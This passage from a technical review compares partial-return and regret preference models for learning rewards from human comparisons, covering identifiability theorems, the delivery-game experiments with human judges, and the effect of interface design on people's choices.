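Normalising the rewards is another common remedy, but it sets their average level without evidence from the judge. In the grid, where every move has a reward of −1, shifting the average to zero would make every reward zero, and the agent would get the same total whether or not it finished.

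Knox and colleagues instead set the reward to zero after the task ends and include segments that end early. Suppose one segment reaches the goal in one move and then stays there for two steps, while another makes three moves without finishing. At −1 per move the sums are −1 and −3, and the partial-return model predicts that the judge will choose the finishing segment with probability 0.88. At +1 per move the sums are 1 and 3, and the probability falls to 0.12, so the judge's choices now distinguish the two reward functions. In the researchers' simulations, the partial-return model did worse without such segments, while the regret model did not seem to need them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes a similar fix, which adds 50 pairs with computer-generated answers to each set of human choices.

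The repair assumes that people also regard the time after a task as worth nothing. Someone judging a delivery robot may instead value an early finish because it frees the robot for the next delivery.

### One-step segments and the discount factor

A discount factor γ has no effect on the partial return of a single step, because the first reward in a segment counts in full. Choices between one-step segments therefore contain no information about γ, although γ can determine the best action. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 three steps later. At γ = 0.9 the later reward is worth 1.46 now, so waiting is better. At γ = 0.7 it is worth 0.69, so the agent should take the immediate reward. Unless someone supplies γ along with the choices, the learner can only decide arbitrarily whether to wait.

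### Why regret-based choices identify the optimal policies

The proof that the regret model is identifiable relies on regret having a minimum of zero, which only segments containing nothing but best actions reach. With unlimited data, the choices rank all segments by regret. The segments at the top of the ranking contain every best action in every state and no others, and a policy is optimal exactly when it uses only those actions. Any reward function that reproduces the choice probabilities must produce the same ranking, and therefore the same optimal policies. The top of a ranking by partial return doesn't identify the best actions in this way, since a segment can have a high partial return just because it started in a good place.

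This argument requires only that the judge choose the segment with less regret more than half the time and be indifferent when the regrets are equal, so it needs neither mistakes nor the exponential formula. If the gamble's prize is 11, she would choose it over playing safe even when the clip shows it losing. If the prize is 9, she would choose playing safe even over a win. The discount factor and any constant added to the rewards also affect regret, because they can change which actions are best.

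The drawback is that the judge must recognise the best actions, which is harder when she has little expertise in the task. *SP3O* (2026) raises this objection and proposes a preference model intermediate between partial return and regret, which may require less knowledge of how the task works.

Regret-based choices can also fail to identify the rewards. At even odds, a gamble that pays 11 or −10 and one that pays 1 or 0 are both worth 0.5 on average, so in both cases playing safe has a regret of 0.5 and gambling has none. Regret-based choices are therefore the same for both gambles, whatever pattern the judge's mistakes follow. But if the agent moves to a place where the chance of winning is only 30 per cent, the first gamble is worth −3.7 and the second 0.3. An agent that had learned rewards of 1 and 0 when the true rewards were 11 and −10 would keep gambling there when it should stop. Choices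 based on partial return, with Boltzmann errors, would have differed between the two gambles.

### Segments, whole trajectories and lotteries

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study such ambiguities in general in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For each kind of data, they work out which changes to the reward function leave the data unchanged, and whether those changes preserve the optimal policies. One of their theorems generalises the example of the gamble that moves. If the data depend on the rewards only through Q*, as regret does, the learned rewards can make any action optimal wherever the probabilities of its outcomes are different in the new environment. The theorem applies to rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, as they do in the gamble.

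Their results on comparisons assume that people judge by discounted return and that the learner knows γ. The table summarises them, leaving aside rewards for steps that the agent can never take.

| What the judge compares | Errors | What remains open | Are the optimal policies fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments of any length | Boltzmann, with known β | Nothing | Yes |
| Whole trajectories | Boltzmann, with known β | Potential shaping | Yes |
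| Segments of any length | None | Scale, and in some tasks all sizes | Not in every task |
| Lotteries over whole trajectories | None | Scale and potential shaping | Yes |

The result in the top row has a short proof. Compare a single step that has reward R with an empty segment, whose return is zero. The log-odds of choosing the step are βR, so

R = (1/β) ln(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the probability of choosing the step. If β is 1 and the judge picks the step 73.1 per cent of the time, its reward is 1. Nobody shows people empty clips, but the proof explains why Skalse and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion than Knox and colleagues. Comparing segments of different lengths stops the constant from cancelling, and a known γ removes the ambiguity of one-step segments.

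*Potential shaping* gives every state a number Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of each step. In the undiscounted grid, let Φ be minus the number of moves left to the goal. A move towards the goal gains 1 point and a move away loses 1, so the rewards change from −1 and −1 to 0 and −2. The intermediate terms cancel along a route, so every route from the starting corner to the goal gains 4 points. The shortest route goes from −4 to 0, and a ten-move route goes from −10 to −6. Comparisons of whole routes therefore cannot separate the two reward functions, but this is harmless because the best routes are the same under both. Comparisons of segments can separate them, since the two segments that start in the centre have equal sums under the original rewards but sums of 0 and −4 after shaping.

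Error-free choices between segments sometimes reveal the sizes of rewards. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a judge is indifferent between one step of type A and two consecutive steps of type B. The reward for an A step must then be 1.9 times the reward for a B step, since 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Whether a task contains enough such ties depends on its rewards.

A more dependable way to learn reward sizes without relying on the judge's mistakes is to ask about *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over trajectories. If the prize is worth 11 to the judge, she would choose an even chance of winning or losing over playing safe, but if it is worth 9, she would refuse the gamble. With a prize of 11, she would be indifferent at a 47.6 per cent chance of winning, and that indifference point fixes the ratio of the prize to the loss. This result goes back to the utility theory of von Neumann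 and Morgenstern. However, the judge has to weigh probabilities over whole trajectories instead of watching two clips.

### Goals and beliefs about what comes next

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider lotteries over unending trajectories too much for a person to process. They ask when ordinary comparisons of segments would reveal the same preferences. In their model, people score a segment by its *bootstrapped return*:

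score = partial return + V(s_n).

V(s_n) is the judge's estimate of the rewards that will follow the final state, and it may be wrong. If the estimate is correct and outcomes are certain, this score equals the value of the starting state minus the regret. The model then makes the same predictions as the regret model for pairs of segments that start in the same state.

In their example, two people both want a robot to reach a treasure quickly, but they prefer different segments because they hold different beliefs about the grid. Segment A ends at the left edge of the grid and has a partial return of −1. Segment B makes progress towards the treasure and has a partial return of −2. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end may expect the robot to lose 6 more points after A and 2 more after B. The totals are then −7 for A and −4 for B, so this person prefers B. Someone who believes that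 the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, close to the treasure, may expect it to lose only 1 more point after A. The totals are then −2 for A and −4 for B, so this person prefers A.

A learner that assumes regret and correctly models the robot as unable to pass through the edge would wrongly infer that the second person attaches a large reward to moving left. A learner that fits bootstrapped return can instead represent her mistaken belief in V, separately from the rewards.

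Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation is possible under two axioms. One is that some reward function represents the person's preferences between lotteries over unending trajectories. The other is that she prefers one segment to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after it. Her beliefs about the task's rules and the agent's policy may be wrong, but they must be the same after every segment, and the starting point must have no lasting effect on the future. Under these axioms, some pair of a reward function and a value function reproduces her choices between segments. In every such pair, the reward function also represents her preferences between lotteries.

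The proof subtracts the average reward of the imagined future from the reward at every step, so that the value of what follows stays finite. This constant depends on the person's beliefs, which is harmless because the theorem compares unending trajectories, where adding a constant to every step changes no preference. The theorem therefore does not solve the constant-shift problem for tasks that stop at a goal.

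The researchers tested the method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people. Both wanted the robot to reach the same corner and stay there, but one believed the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the same rewards from both. When the segments were three states long and ended in different states, it needed roughly 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a reward scale of 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the simulated person's estimates of the future were larger. It was faster when both segments ended in the same state, because the estimates then cancelled.

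Marklund and Van Roy also ask what happens when the learner assumes the wrong model. The table shows whether a learner that sees unlimited choices by a person finds a reward function that matches the person's goals. In the rows on regret, the learner knows how the task really works.

| How the person chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
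|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

When people choose by partial return, a learner can safely assume bootstrapped return because it can set V to zero everywhere, but assuming regret can lead it to the wrong policy. Suppose that staying in a good state gives a slightly negative reward, while leaving gives zero reward but leads to a bad state where every step gives a reward of −1. Someone who chooses by partial return prefers the single step that leaves. A learner that assumes regret infers from this that leaving is the best action.

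A learner that assumes partial return can make the opposite kind of mistake. Suppose one action has a reward of 0 and leads to a state the judge values at 1, while another has a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state she values at −1. Adding reward and value, she scores them 1 and −0.5, so she usually picks the action with less reward. If this pair comes up often enough, the learner will give that action the higher reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that this learner recovers the judge's value function instead of her rewards if each comparison is between single steps from the same state and the comparisons connect all the states. The mistake does less harm when the judge chooses by regret and her beliefs are correct. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that the learner then recovers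 the optimal advantage, which has the same best policies as the true rewards.

### Unlimited answers from a perfect judge

All these theorems are about what can be learned from unlimited choices. Knox and colleagues counted nearly 30 million pairs of three-step segments in the small delivery game they used for their experiment, but they collected fewer than 2,000 usable answers from people. With so few answers, a learner has to generalise to pairs it has not seen, and the proofs don't cover how well it does so. A model that is identifiable from unlimited choices could still need more answers than one that is not.

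The proofs also assume that the learner finds the reward function with the lowest loss. For the regret model this takes a lot of computation, because each candidate reward function has its own best actions, which the learner has to work out before it can calculate any regrets. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that in tasks with several objectives, where judges choose between four possible answers, the loss can also have several local minima, and a learner may settle in the wrong one.

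More basically, the theorems assume that the judge follows the model exactly. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data are unlikely to satisfy this assumption. If the judge departs from the model, there may be no reward function that reproduces her choices, in which case the best-fitting one depends on which pairs she sees. The theorems also provide no evidence about how people choose. Knox and colleagues present theirs as an analysis of which preference model one would want people to follow, and separately test whether people follow the regret model.

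Limited data can change which kind of judge one would want. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, so a judge who goes by regret prefers it. But an agent trained on a limited number of answers may drive imperfectly and go over the edge. In the paper's alternative model, the judge measures each action against what she thinks the agent will be able to do after training, not against perfect behaviour. She should still assume that the agent will act optimally if the answers are unlimited and free of error and the agent can learn any policy. Otherwise, that assumption can lead her to recommend the cliff road when the trained car can't drive it safely.

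## Experiments in which people compared an agent's trajectories

The theorems on partial return and regret assume a judge who follows one of the two models exactly. Knox and colleagues tested which model better predicts real choices. They taught people the rewards in a delivery game, asked them to compare short clips of it, and calculated the partial return and regret of every clip. Regret predicted the answers better, although neither model predicted individual answers well. In later experiments, some of the same researchers moved people's choices towards one model or the other by changing what the screen showed, how people were trained or what question they answered.

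### The delivery game

A van moves around a ten-by-ten grid, one square at a time, and every move has a certain outcome. The rewards are as follows.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the destination, which ends the task | +50 |
| Hitting a sheep, which ends the task | −50 |
| Moving onto a white road square | −1 |
| Moving onto a brick square | −2 |
| A coin on the square | +1 extra |
| A roadblock on the square | −1 extra |

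Coins stay in place after the van collects them. A coin can cancel the cost of a white square but can never make a move profitable.

Suppose the van is six moves from the destination, all on white road, and there is a coin on the next square in the wrong direction. In clip A, the van moves onto the coin, off it and onto it again. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the destination.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
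|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 − 1 + 0 = −1 | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 |
| State value at the start | 45 | 45 |
| State value at the end | 44 | 48 |
| Regret | 45 − (−1 + 44) = 2 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |

With β = 1, the partial-return model predicts that people will choose A with probability 0.88, and the regret model predicts that they will choose B with the same probability.

The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The instructions expressed all rewards in dollars and described the goal as maximising the van's financial outcome. Participants drove the van on practice maps that each introduced one or two ideas, then played two rounds on the map used in the test. They then judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. They could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the last of these.

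The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for scoring too low on a test of how well they understood the game. They excluded another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not, which they took as a sign of confusion or inattention. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 answers about 1,245 different pairs of clips.

### Which model predicted the choices better

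For each model, the researchers fitted the scale of the rewards to nine tenths of the answers and measured the cross-entropy loss on the rest. They repeated this ten times so that every answer was in the test set once. The last column of the table converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers people gave.

| Preference model | Test loss | Typical probability |
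|---|---|---|
| Even odds for every pair | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Separate weights for start value, partial return and end value | 0.548 | 58% |

All the models did so poorly partly because people could answer "same", and no model can have a loss below 0.693 on such an answer. The researchers had also picked many pairs on which the two models disagree, which makes the data a sensitive test of one model against the other but not a typical sample of clips.

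The model in the bottom row includes the other two as special cases. Partial return gives the start and end values no weight, while regret gives the start value a weight of −1 and the partial return and end value weights of +1. The fitted weights, scaled so that the largest was 1, were −0.53 for the start value, 1 for the partial return and 0.94 for the end value. People therefore cared about where a clip ended almost as much as about the rewards within it, but allowed for where it started only about half as much as the regret model assumes. In the example with the coin, the unscaled weights give a probability of 0.65 that a person prefers clip B.

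In a separate test of pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the clip in which the state value improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. The researchers could run this test only for differences of 1 and 2 points, because the others had too few informative answers. The result is still direct evidence that people considered something besides summed reward.

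Knox and colleagues also tried adding a fixed share of random answers to each model, as Christiano and colleagues had done with a share of 10 per cent. This did not improve any model's predictions.

### Learning the rewards from the choices

The researchers then used the choices to learn a reward function with six adjustable weights, once with each model. They calculated the best policy for each learned reward function and scored it by the true rewards, on a scale where 0 is as good as driving at random and 1 is optimal. They counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal. To vary the amount of data, they divided the answers into equal parts and learned a reward function from each part.

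| Answers in each part | Result | p-value for the difference in scores |
|---|---|---|
| About 18 | Regret near-optimal more often | 0.076 |
| About 36 | Regret near-optimal more often | 0.003 |
| About 91 | Regret near-optimal more often | 0.007 |
| About 181 | Both always near-optimal, regret usually slightly better | 0.028 |
| About 362 | Both always near-optimal, regret slightly better | 0.043 |

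With enough answers, the choice of model made little practical difference on this map. It sometimes mattered more when the researchers tested the learned rewards on 100 other maps. With training sets of about 91 or 362 answers, rewards learned with the partial-return model failed to produce near-optimal behaviour about twice as often as those learned with the regret model. The two models did about equally well with the largest and the very smallest training sets.

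With only the first 1,437 answers, the partial-return model scored −12.7, far worse than driving at random, while the regret model scored 0.999. The researchers therefore collected a second batch of answers to help the partial-return model, which reached the results above only because of this added data. In some of the new pairs, only one clip ended the task, and in others, the two clips ended it after different numbers of moves. When the researchers removed the clips that finished early, the partial-return model's score fell back to −12.7.

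The cost of driving is a constant added to every move, so the first batch could not have revealed it even if everyone had judged by partial return. This failure is therefore not evidence about how people choose. The loss and the correlation are better evidence.

### Limits of the delivery study

The study's design may have favoured regret. The clips were only three moves long, so most of a move's consequences came after the clip had ended, and partial return leaves those out. The instructions also asked people to think about the van's overall profit, which gave them a reason to look beyond three moves. Christiano and colleagues instead told their contractors to judge only what they saw in the segment.

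People had also driven on the test map, so they had some idea of how far each square was from the destination. Someone who watches two seconds of a simulated robot usually knows much less about what it could do next. The researchers did try to make the test hard for their own model by designing a game in which bad moves are easy to spot but the best move usually isn't.

The experiment used answers only from the 50 people who best understood the rewards, about a third of those who took part. This selection suits a test of how people combine known rewards. In ordinary preference learning, though, nobody tells people what each step is worth, so a mismatch between the model and their choices could come from how they value the steps as well as from how they add up those values.

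### Showing people the numbers

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and three colleagues, all of whom had worked on the delivery study, asked whether people could be influenced to fit a preference model more closely, rather than changing the model to fit people. They kept the rewards in each game fixed and changed how they asked for choices. The table shows how often people's answers matched each of two strict rules, one that always picks the clip with the higher partial return and one that always picks the clip with less regret. In each cell, the first figure is for an untreated control group and the second is for people steered towards that rule.

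| Change | Matches with partial return | Matches with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the number for each clip | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training people to use the number | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training in one game, testing in another | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing only the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In every control group, regret matched more answers than partial return did.

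In the first experiment, one group saw the partial return of each clip, labelled as its score. A second group saw each clip's regret, labelled as its opportunity cost, and the control group saw neither. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but the first two groups' answers moved significantly towards the predictions of the model whose number they saw. In most cases, the researchers also learned near-optimal rewards more often from these groups' answers than from the control group's.

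The 2026 revision reports group sizes of 39, 43 and 42, which cover only the first round of data collection. The 2025 version reports 64, 65 and 50, which cover both rounds. The second round supplied more than 40 per cent of the answers in the treated groups but only 21 per cent in the control group. It also used different kinds of trajectory pairs, and if those were easier to judge, they may explain some of the improvement.

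The control group's data may also come from the 2022 study. Each had 50 people over two rounds, with 375 answers from the second round. If the researchers reused the data, this control group is not a second test of how people choose without help.

A designer could not use this method in practice, because showing people the partial return or regret requires already knowing the reward function. The experiment was meant to show how much people's choices can change, and the remaining experiments used methods that do not require showing people the rewards.

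### Training people to follow a rule

For the training experiment, the researchers recruited new people through Prolific, another site for paid studies, and assigned ten to each group. One group learned to calculate the "score so far", which is the partial return. Another group learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is the partial return plus the value of the last state. Both clips in a pair started on the same square, so ranking them by the biggest possible final score gives the same order as ranking them by regret.

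After practising the calculation, participants judged six pairs in their own way. The researchers then explained the rule, gave feedback on six more pairs, warned against common mistakes and gave feedback on another six. In the main test, participants judged 50 pairs on a new map without feedback. The researchers also reworded the question to match the rule, for example to "which path has the highest score so far?", so the experiment measures the combined effect of training and wording.

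All three groups judged the same 500 pairs, which removes the problem with the first experiment. Both kinds of training made people's choices fit the intended model significantly better. However, each group's answers came from only ten people, and the statistical tests treated each pair as a separate observation, so the p-values probably overstate how certain the results are.

People in the control group learned what the score so far was and saw it while they practised driving, but nobody taught them about state values or gave them a rule for choosing. They were then asked "Which path do you prefer?" Their choices matched regret 68.8 per cent of the time and partial return 53.7 per cent. Partial return may do badly on this measure partly because many three-move clips tie exactly on it, so it can't predict a choice between them.

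People also agreed more often with the regret rule. When the researchers asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), the average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. People trained on partial return were thus often giving answers they did not fully agree with.

Closer conformity to a preference model did not always lead to better learned rewards. Rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often when they came from the regret-trained group's answers than from the control group's. But the partial-return model did worse with answers from the group trained on partial return than with the control group's. It also learned good rewards from people trained to judge by regret, possibly because it had recovered the optimal advantage, which works as well as the true rewards.

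The researchers blame the poor result on missing pairs. They had sampled the clips mostly at random, to imitate ordinary data collection, so the data contained few of the early finishes that the partial-return model needs. When they added 50 suitable pairs with computer-generated answers, the partial-return model did better with every group's data and at every training size. The researchers conclude that all the training improved the learned rewards, but in their summary of the results they mark this case as worse than the control.

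### Taking the rule to a new game

A designer who wants to train judges usually has no reward function for the task, so the researchers also tested whether training in one game carries over to another. New participants learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged clips of a spaceship travelling to Earth. The spaceship game had different rewards, including −5 for an ordinary move, −15 for crossing an asteroid field and −100 for the worst ending. Each group again had ten people.

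Among people trained to choose by partial return, 86.3 per cent of choices in the new game matched that rule, compared with 60.0 per cent in the control group. Training people to choose by regret had no detectable effect, as 72.6 per cent of their choices matched regret, compared with 72.9 per cent in the control group.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that the regret group was tired because it had to learn about two games and a harder calculation. The group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), compared with 1.2 in the partial-return group. It also rated its own ability to work out the number lower, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0. The second difference supports the explanation better than the first, since 2.4 is still close to "very easy". Another possible reason, which the researchers also mention, is that untreated people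 already fitted the regret model fairly well, leaving less to gain.

In the new game, the rewards learned from either trained group's answers were better than those learned from the control group's. The result for regret training is puzzling, because that training had not brought people's choices measurably closer to the regret model. The researchers compared performance curves without a statistical test, and each group had ten people, so the improvement may be due to chance.

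### Changing only the question

The cheapest change is to reword the question. The researchers drafted several versions and chose between them by a vote among themselves. Nine people in each group then answered one of these:

- **Control:** "Which path do you prefer?"
- **Partial return:** "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- **Regret:** "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The question about immediate outcomes modestly but significantly increased the share of choices that matched partial return, from 54.8 to 65.2 per cent. The question about decision-making made no significant difference. People's choices still varied with the change in state value whichever question they answered, so asking about immediate outcomes did not stop them from considering what might come next. The researchers learned near-optimal rewards more often with either new question than with the neutral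 one.

The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 participants. They settled for nine people in each of these groups because they could not find a tenth for the regret group who passed the comprehension test, and the pool of available participants might have changed if they had kept looking.

### Good decisions and lucky outcomes

When every move has a certain outcome, a clip with less regret also leaves the van with better prospects relative to where it started. The experiments so far therefore cannot show whether people judge the decisions in a clip or their results. To separate the two, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that carry the van to another tunnel at random, free of charge. On average, entering a tunnel helps when the van is far from the destination and hurts when it is close. A van that enters a tunnel near the destination may still come out somewhere better by luck.

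Under regret, a bad bet counts as a mistake whether or not it pays off. An alternative measure, the *change in expected return*, is the partial return plus the value of the final state minus the value of the first. It includes luck, so a bad bet that pays off gets credit.

Each group of ten people answered either the neutral question, the question about decision-making, or "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers meant the last question to draw attention to where the van ended up. Neither of the last two questions made choices fit its intended model significantly better. The question about where to start instead made choices fit the regret model significantly better. Since the researchers ran many tests on small groups, this one unintended result is weak evidence.

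In the control group, the change in expected return matched 67.8 per cent of answers and regret matched 65.9 per cent. The difference is too small to settle whether people prefer trajectories for the agent's good decisions or its good luck. The experiment had no group steered towards partial return.

### What it means that choices follow the interface

All groups in each experiment learned the same rewards, but their answers depended on what they saw and which question they were asked. How well a preference model describes people therefore depends partly on how their answers are collected. The partial-return model might describe people well when the screen displays a running score and badly when they are asked a general question about which path they prefer. A model fitted to answers collected in one way may not suit answers collected in another.

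In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues go further, arguing that annotators' answers often do not reflect genuine preferences. They point to decades of research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion, formed preferences on the spot from cues in the context, or understood the same question differently. They think researchers have to establish that the answers measure what people want before working out how to combine them.

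The delivery experiments don't support such a strong conclusion. Someone can consistently choose clip A when asked which has the higher score so far and clip B when asked which shows the better decision, because these are different questions about the same rewards. The learner makes a mistake when it treats both answers as the same kind of evidence. It can learn from an answer about outcomes that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from an answer about decisions that buying the ticket was unwise. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of answers and learning from each with the model that fits it.

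People can easily add up a score when a coin is worth a dollar and each move has a price. A person judging whether a backflip looks elegant has no such values to add, and training her to report a sum assumes that she can put a number on every moment. The method's success in a spaceship game does not show that it would work for backflips, because that game also has explicit rewards.

### Other human data

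No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison between partial return and regret with human judges. The interface experiments have four authors, all of whom also worked on the 2022 study. The control groups in these newer experiments add some support, since regret again matched more of the answers with different people from a different recruitment site and, in one case, a different game. But each group had only nine or ten members. *SP3O*, from August 2026, still cites the 2022 study for the claim that partial return misdescribes human choices.

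The test is difficult partly because it needs a task whose rewards the judges know and whose state values the researchers can calculate. Most robot tasks meet neither condition. Data from these tasks can show that people's choices depart from the task's reward, but not which rule people follow instead.

In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robot behaviour. Each clip's total reward was displayed above it as a reference for close calls. In some comparisons most of the volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower total, because behaviour that scores well can look clumsy or indirect. In the delivery game, by contrast, displaying a score moved people's choices strongly towards it. The five volunteers may have been adding up rewards of their own, as may the people whose labels Kim and colleagues collected.

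Larger collections of human answers exist, but researchers have mostly used them to compare learning algorithms. For example, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses a simulated judge in its main experiments that always picks the trajectory with the higher summed reward. It then tests its methods on crowd-sourced answers that another team published in 2023. The researchers suspect that answers pooled from many people mix several patterns of preference, which may be hard for their algorithms to capture.

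## What is learned when the assumed judge is wrong

Regret predicted people's choices in the delivery game better than partial return did, yet researchers have trained many agents successfully with the partial-return model. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 paper by Knox and others, offers an explanation. If people judge by regret while the learner assumes partial return, it learns optimal advantages instead of rewards. An agent that maximises these advantages can still behave optimally, and may even learn faster, but errors in the learned advantages can keep it from ever finishing its task.

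### Why the advantage works as a reward

Both preference models add up a number, g, over the steps of each trajectory and apply the logistic function to the difference between the two sums. In the partial-return model, g is the reward, and in the regret model, it is the optimal advantage. The learner looks for the g that best explains the choices. If the judge chose by regret, that g is the optimal advantage, even if the designer calls it a reward.

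The three-by-three grid shows what the agent then receives. Suppose an agent that tries to move past the edge of the grid stays where it is and still loses a point.

| Move | True reward | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One square closer to the goal | −1 | 0 |
| Into the edge of the board | −1 | −1 |
| One square further from the goal | −1 | −2 |

Since no advantage is above zero, no trajectory can have a total above zero, and the agent reaches zero exactly when it takes only best actions. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the true rewards. This holds for any discount factor γ, since a discounted sum of zeros is still zero. One-step comparisons of partial return don't determine γ, but the designer's choice of it doesn't change which policies are optimal.

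The advantage also makes learning easier. Under the true rewards, every move carries the same penalty, so the agent needs many attempts to learn which squares lead to the goal sooner. Under the advantage, a wrong move immediately earns a lower reward than a right one. Using the advantage as the reward is potential shaping with the state value as Φ, a choice Ng, Harada and Russell recommended in 1999 because it leaves little to learn.

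One experiment trained agents in 100 random grid worlds with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. A program supplied 100,000 comparisons, always preferring the trajectory with less regret. Agents learned significantly faster from the learned advantage than from the true reward, and faster still from the exact advantage. An agent that skipped reinforcement learning and picked the action with the highest learned advantage did better than all of these. The standard procedure therefore works with such a judge, but its second stage, reinforcement learning, is wasted effort because the learned advantage can already be used to choose actions.

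In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, simulated robots sometimes did slightly better with a learned reward than with the true one. A learned advantage does not explain this, because the judge in those runs chose by summed reward.

### When errors make a loop profitable

With limited data, the learned advantages contain errors. Choices between equally long segments also can't show whether a constant has been added to the advantage at every step. The constant doesn't affect an agent that picks the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, but it may affect an agent that adds the advantages up.

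Suppose all the learner's estimates in the grid are 1.5 too high. A move away from the goal now scores −0.5 and a move back scores 1.5. The agent gains 1 point each time it moves away and back, and it can repeat this forever, whereas it would stop gaining points if it reached the goal. It therefore never finishes, even though the learner has ranked the actions in every square correctly.

Errors in the other direction are harmful in tasks that are best continued indefinitely. If every loop has a slightly negative total reward, an agent that does not discount future reward will accept any finite penalty to end the task.

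The researchers checked how often this matters in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids. They compared an agent that used the learned numbers as rewards with one that picked the highest number in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the difference fitted their hypothesis about the highest-scoring loop, and in the other two both agents were near-optimal. The small number of differences is encouraging, but no grid was larger than five squares by two. The researchers also could not say what determines whether the best loop's total is positive or negative, so a designer cannot predict the bias.

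Their remedy, which they had also proposed for the constant-shift problem, is to include segments that continue after the task has ended. A judge who goes by regret assigns zero regret to these extra steps, just as she does to a best action. Comparisons that include them therefore pull the highest number in each state towards zero. In 30 random grids, the highest numbers were significantly closer to zero at every size of training set, though not exactly zero. Agents that used the numbers as rewards did poorly without the extra steps and much better with them. The extra steps barely affected agents that picked the action with the highest number.

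A designer could instead subtract the highest number in each state from every number in that state, so that the best action scores exactly zero. This removed every difference between the two kinds of agent in the small grids. The researchers advise against it because it relies on people judging by regret. If people judge by partial return, the learned numbers are the true rewards, and the subtraction would erase the penalty for moving in the grid, just as normalising does.

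All the judges in these experiments were programs that followed the regret model, but the people in the delivery game gave the value of the starting state only about half the weight that regret requires. A sum of advantages cannot represent the missing half. A learner that adds up rewards would tend to account for it by rewarding steps taken in valuable states, even when the steps are bad. In that game, this did little harm once the learner had enough answers.

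### Which wrong models still give a usable reward

People might depart from an assumed model in many ways besides regret. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied what a learner infers when its assumed model is wrong, using demonstrations rather than comparisons. Their learner has unlimited data on how a person acts, assumes a formula that links actions to rewards, and finds a reward function that would produce the person's behaviour under that formula. The table shows what must be true of the person for the learned reward function to be usable. Under the maximum causal entropy model, people maximise reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

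| Formula the learner assumes | When it finds the right optimal policies | When it ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | The person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | The person is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Always optimal | The person takes all the best actions and no others | Never |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | The person differs only in the weight of the bonus |

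Suppose three actions have values of 2, 1 and 0, and a person takes them 50, 20 and 30 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly infers that the first action is best, but it wrongly ranks the third above the second. This mistake affects the learner's choice only when the first action is unavailable.

The Boltzmann model can therefore be wrong about people's errors in many ways and still give the right optimal policies. If the errors follow a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel, for example, the best action is still the most probable. The model fails when someone makes the same mistake more often than not.

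None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor (γ) or a wrong assumption about how actions change the state. Suppose a person gives up a reward of 1 now for a reward of 2 three steps later, as someone with a γ of 0.9 should. A learner that assumes a γ of 0.7 would infer that the later reward is above 2.9. An agent that plans with the correct γ but this inflated reward would wait up to ten steps for it, although the true reward justifies waiting at most six. Skalse and Abate expect a small error in γ to cause only a small error in behaviour, but they leave this case to later work.

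These results do not carry over directly to comparisons. Fitting the partial-return model does not require a model of how actions lead to new states, so errors in such a model cannot affect it, though they can still affect a learner that assumes regret. But it is not enough that the judge usually picks the better option, as the gamble example showed.

### How a small error in the model can grow

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also studied demonstrations, but asked how much error in the human model leads to how much error in the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the model's probabilities move away from the true ones.

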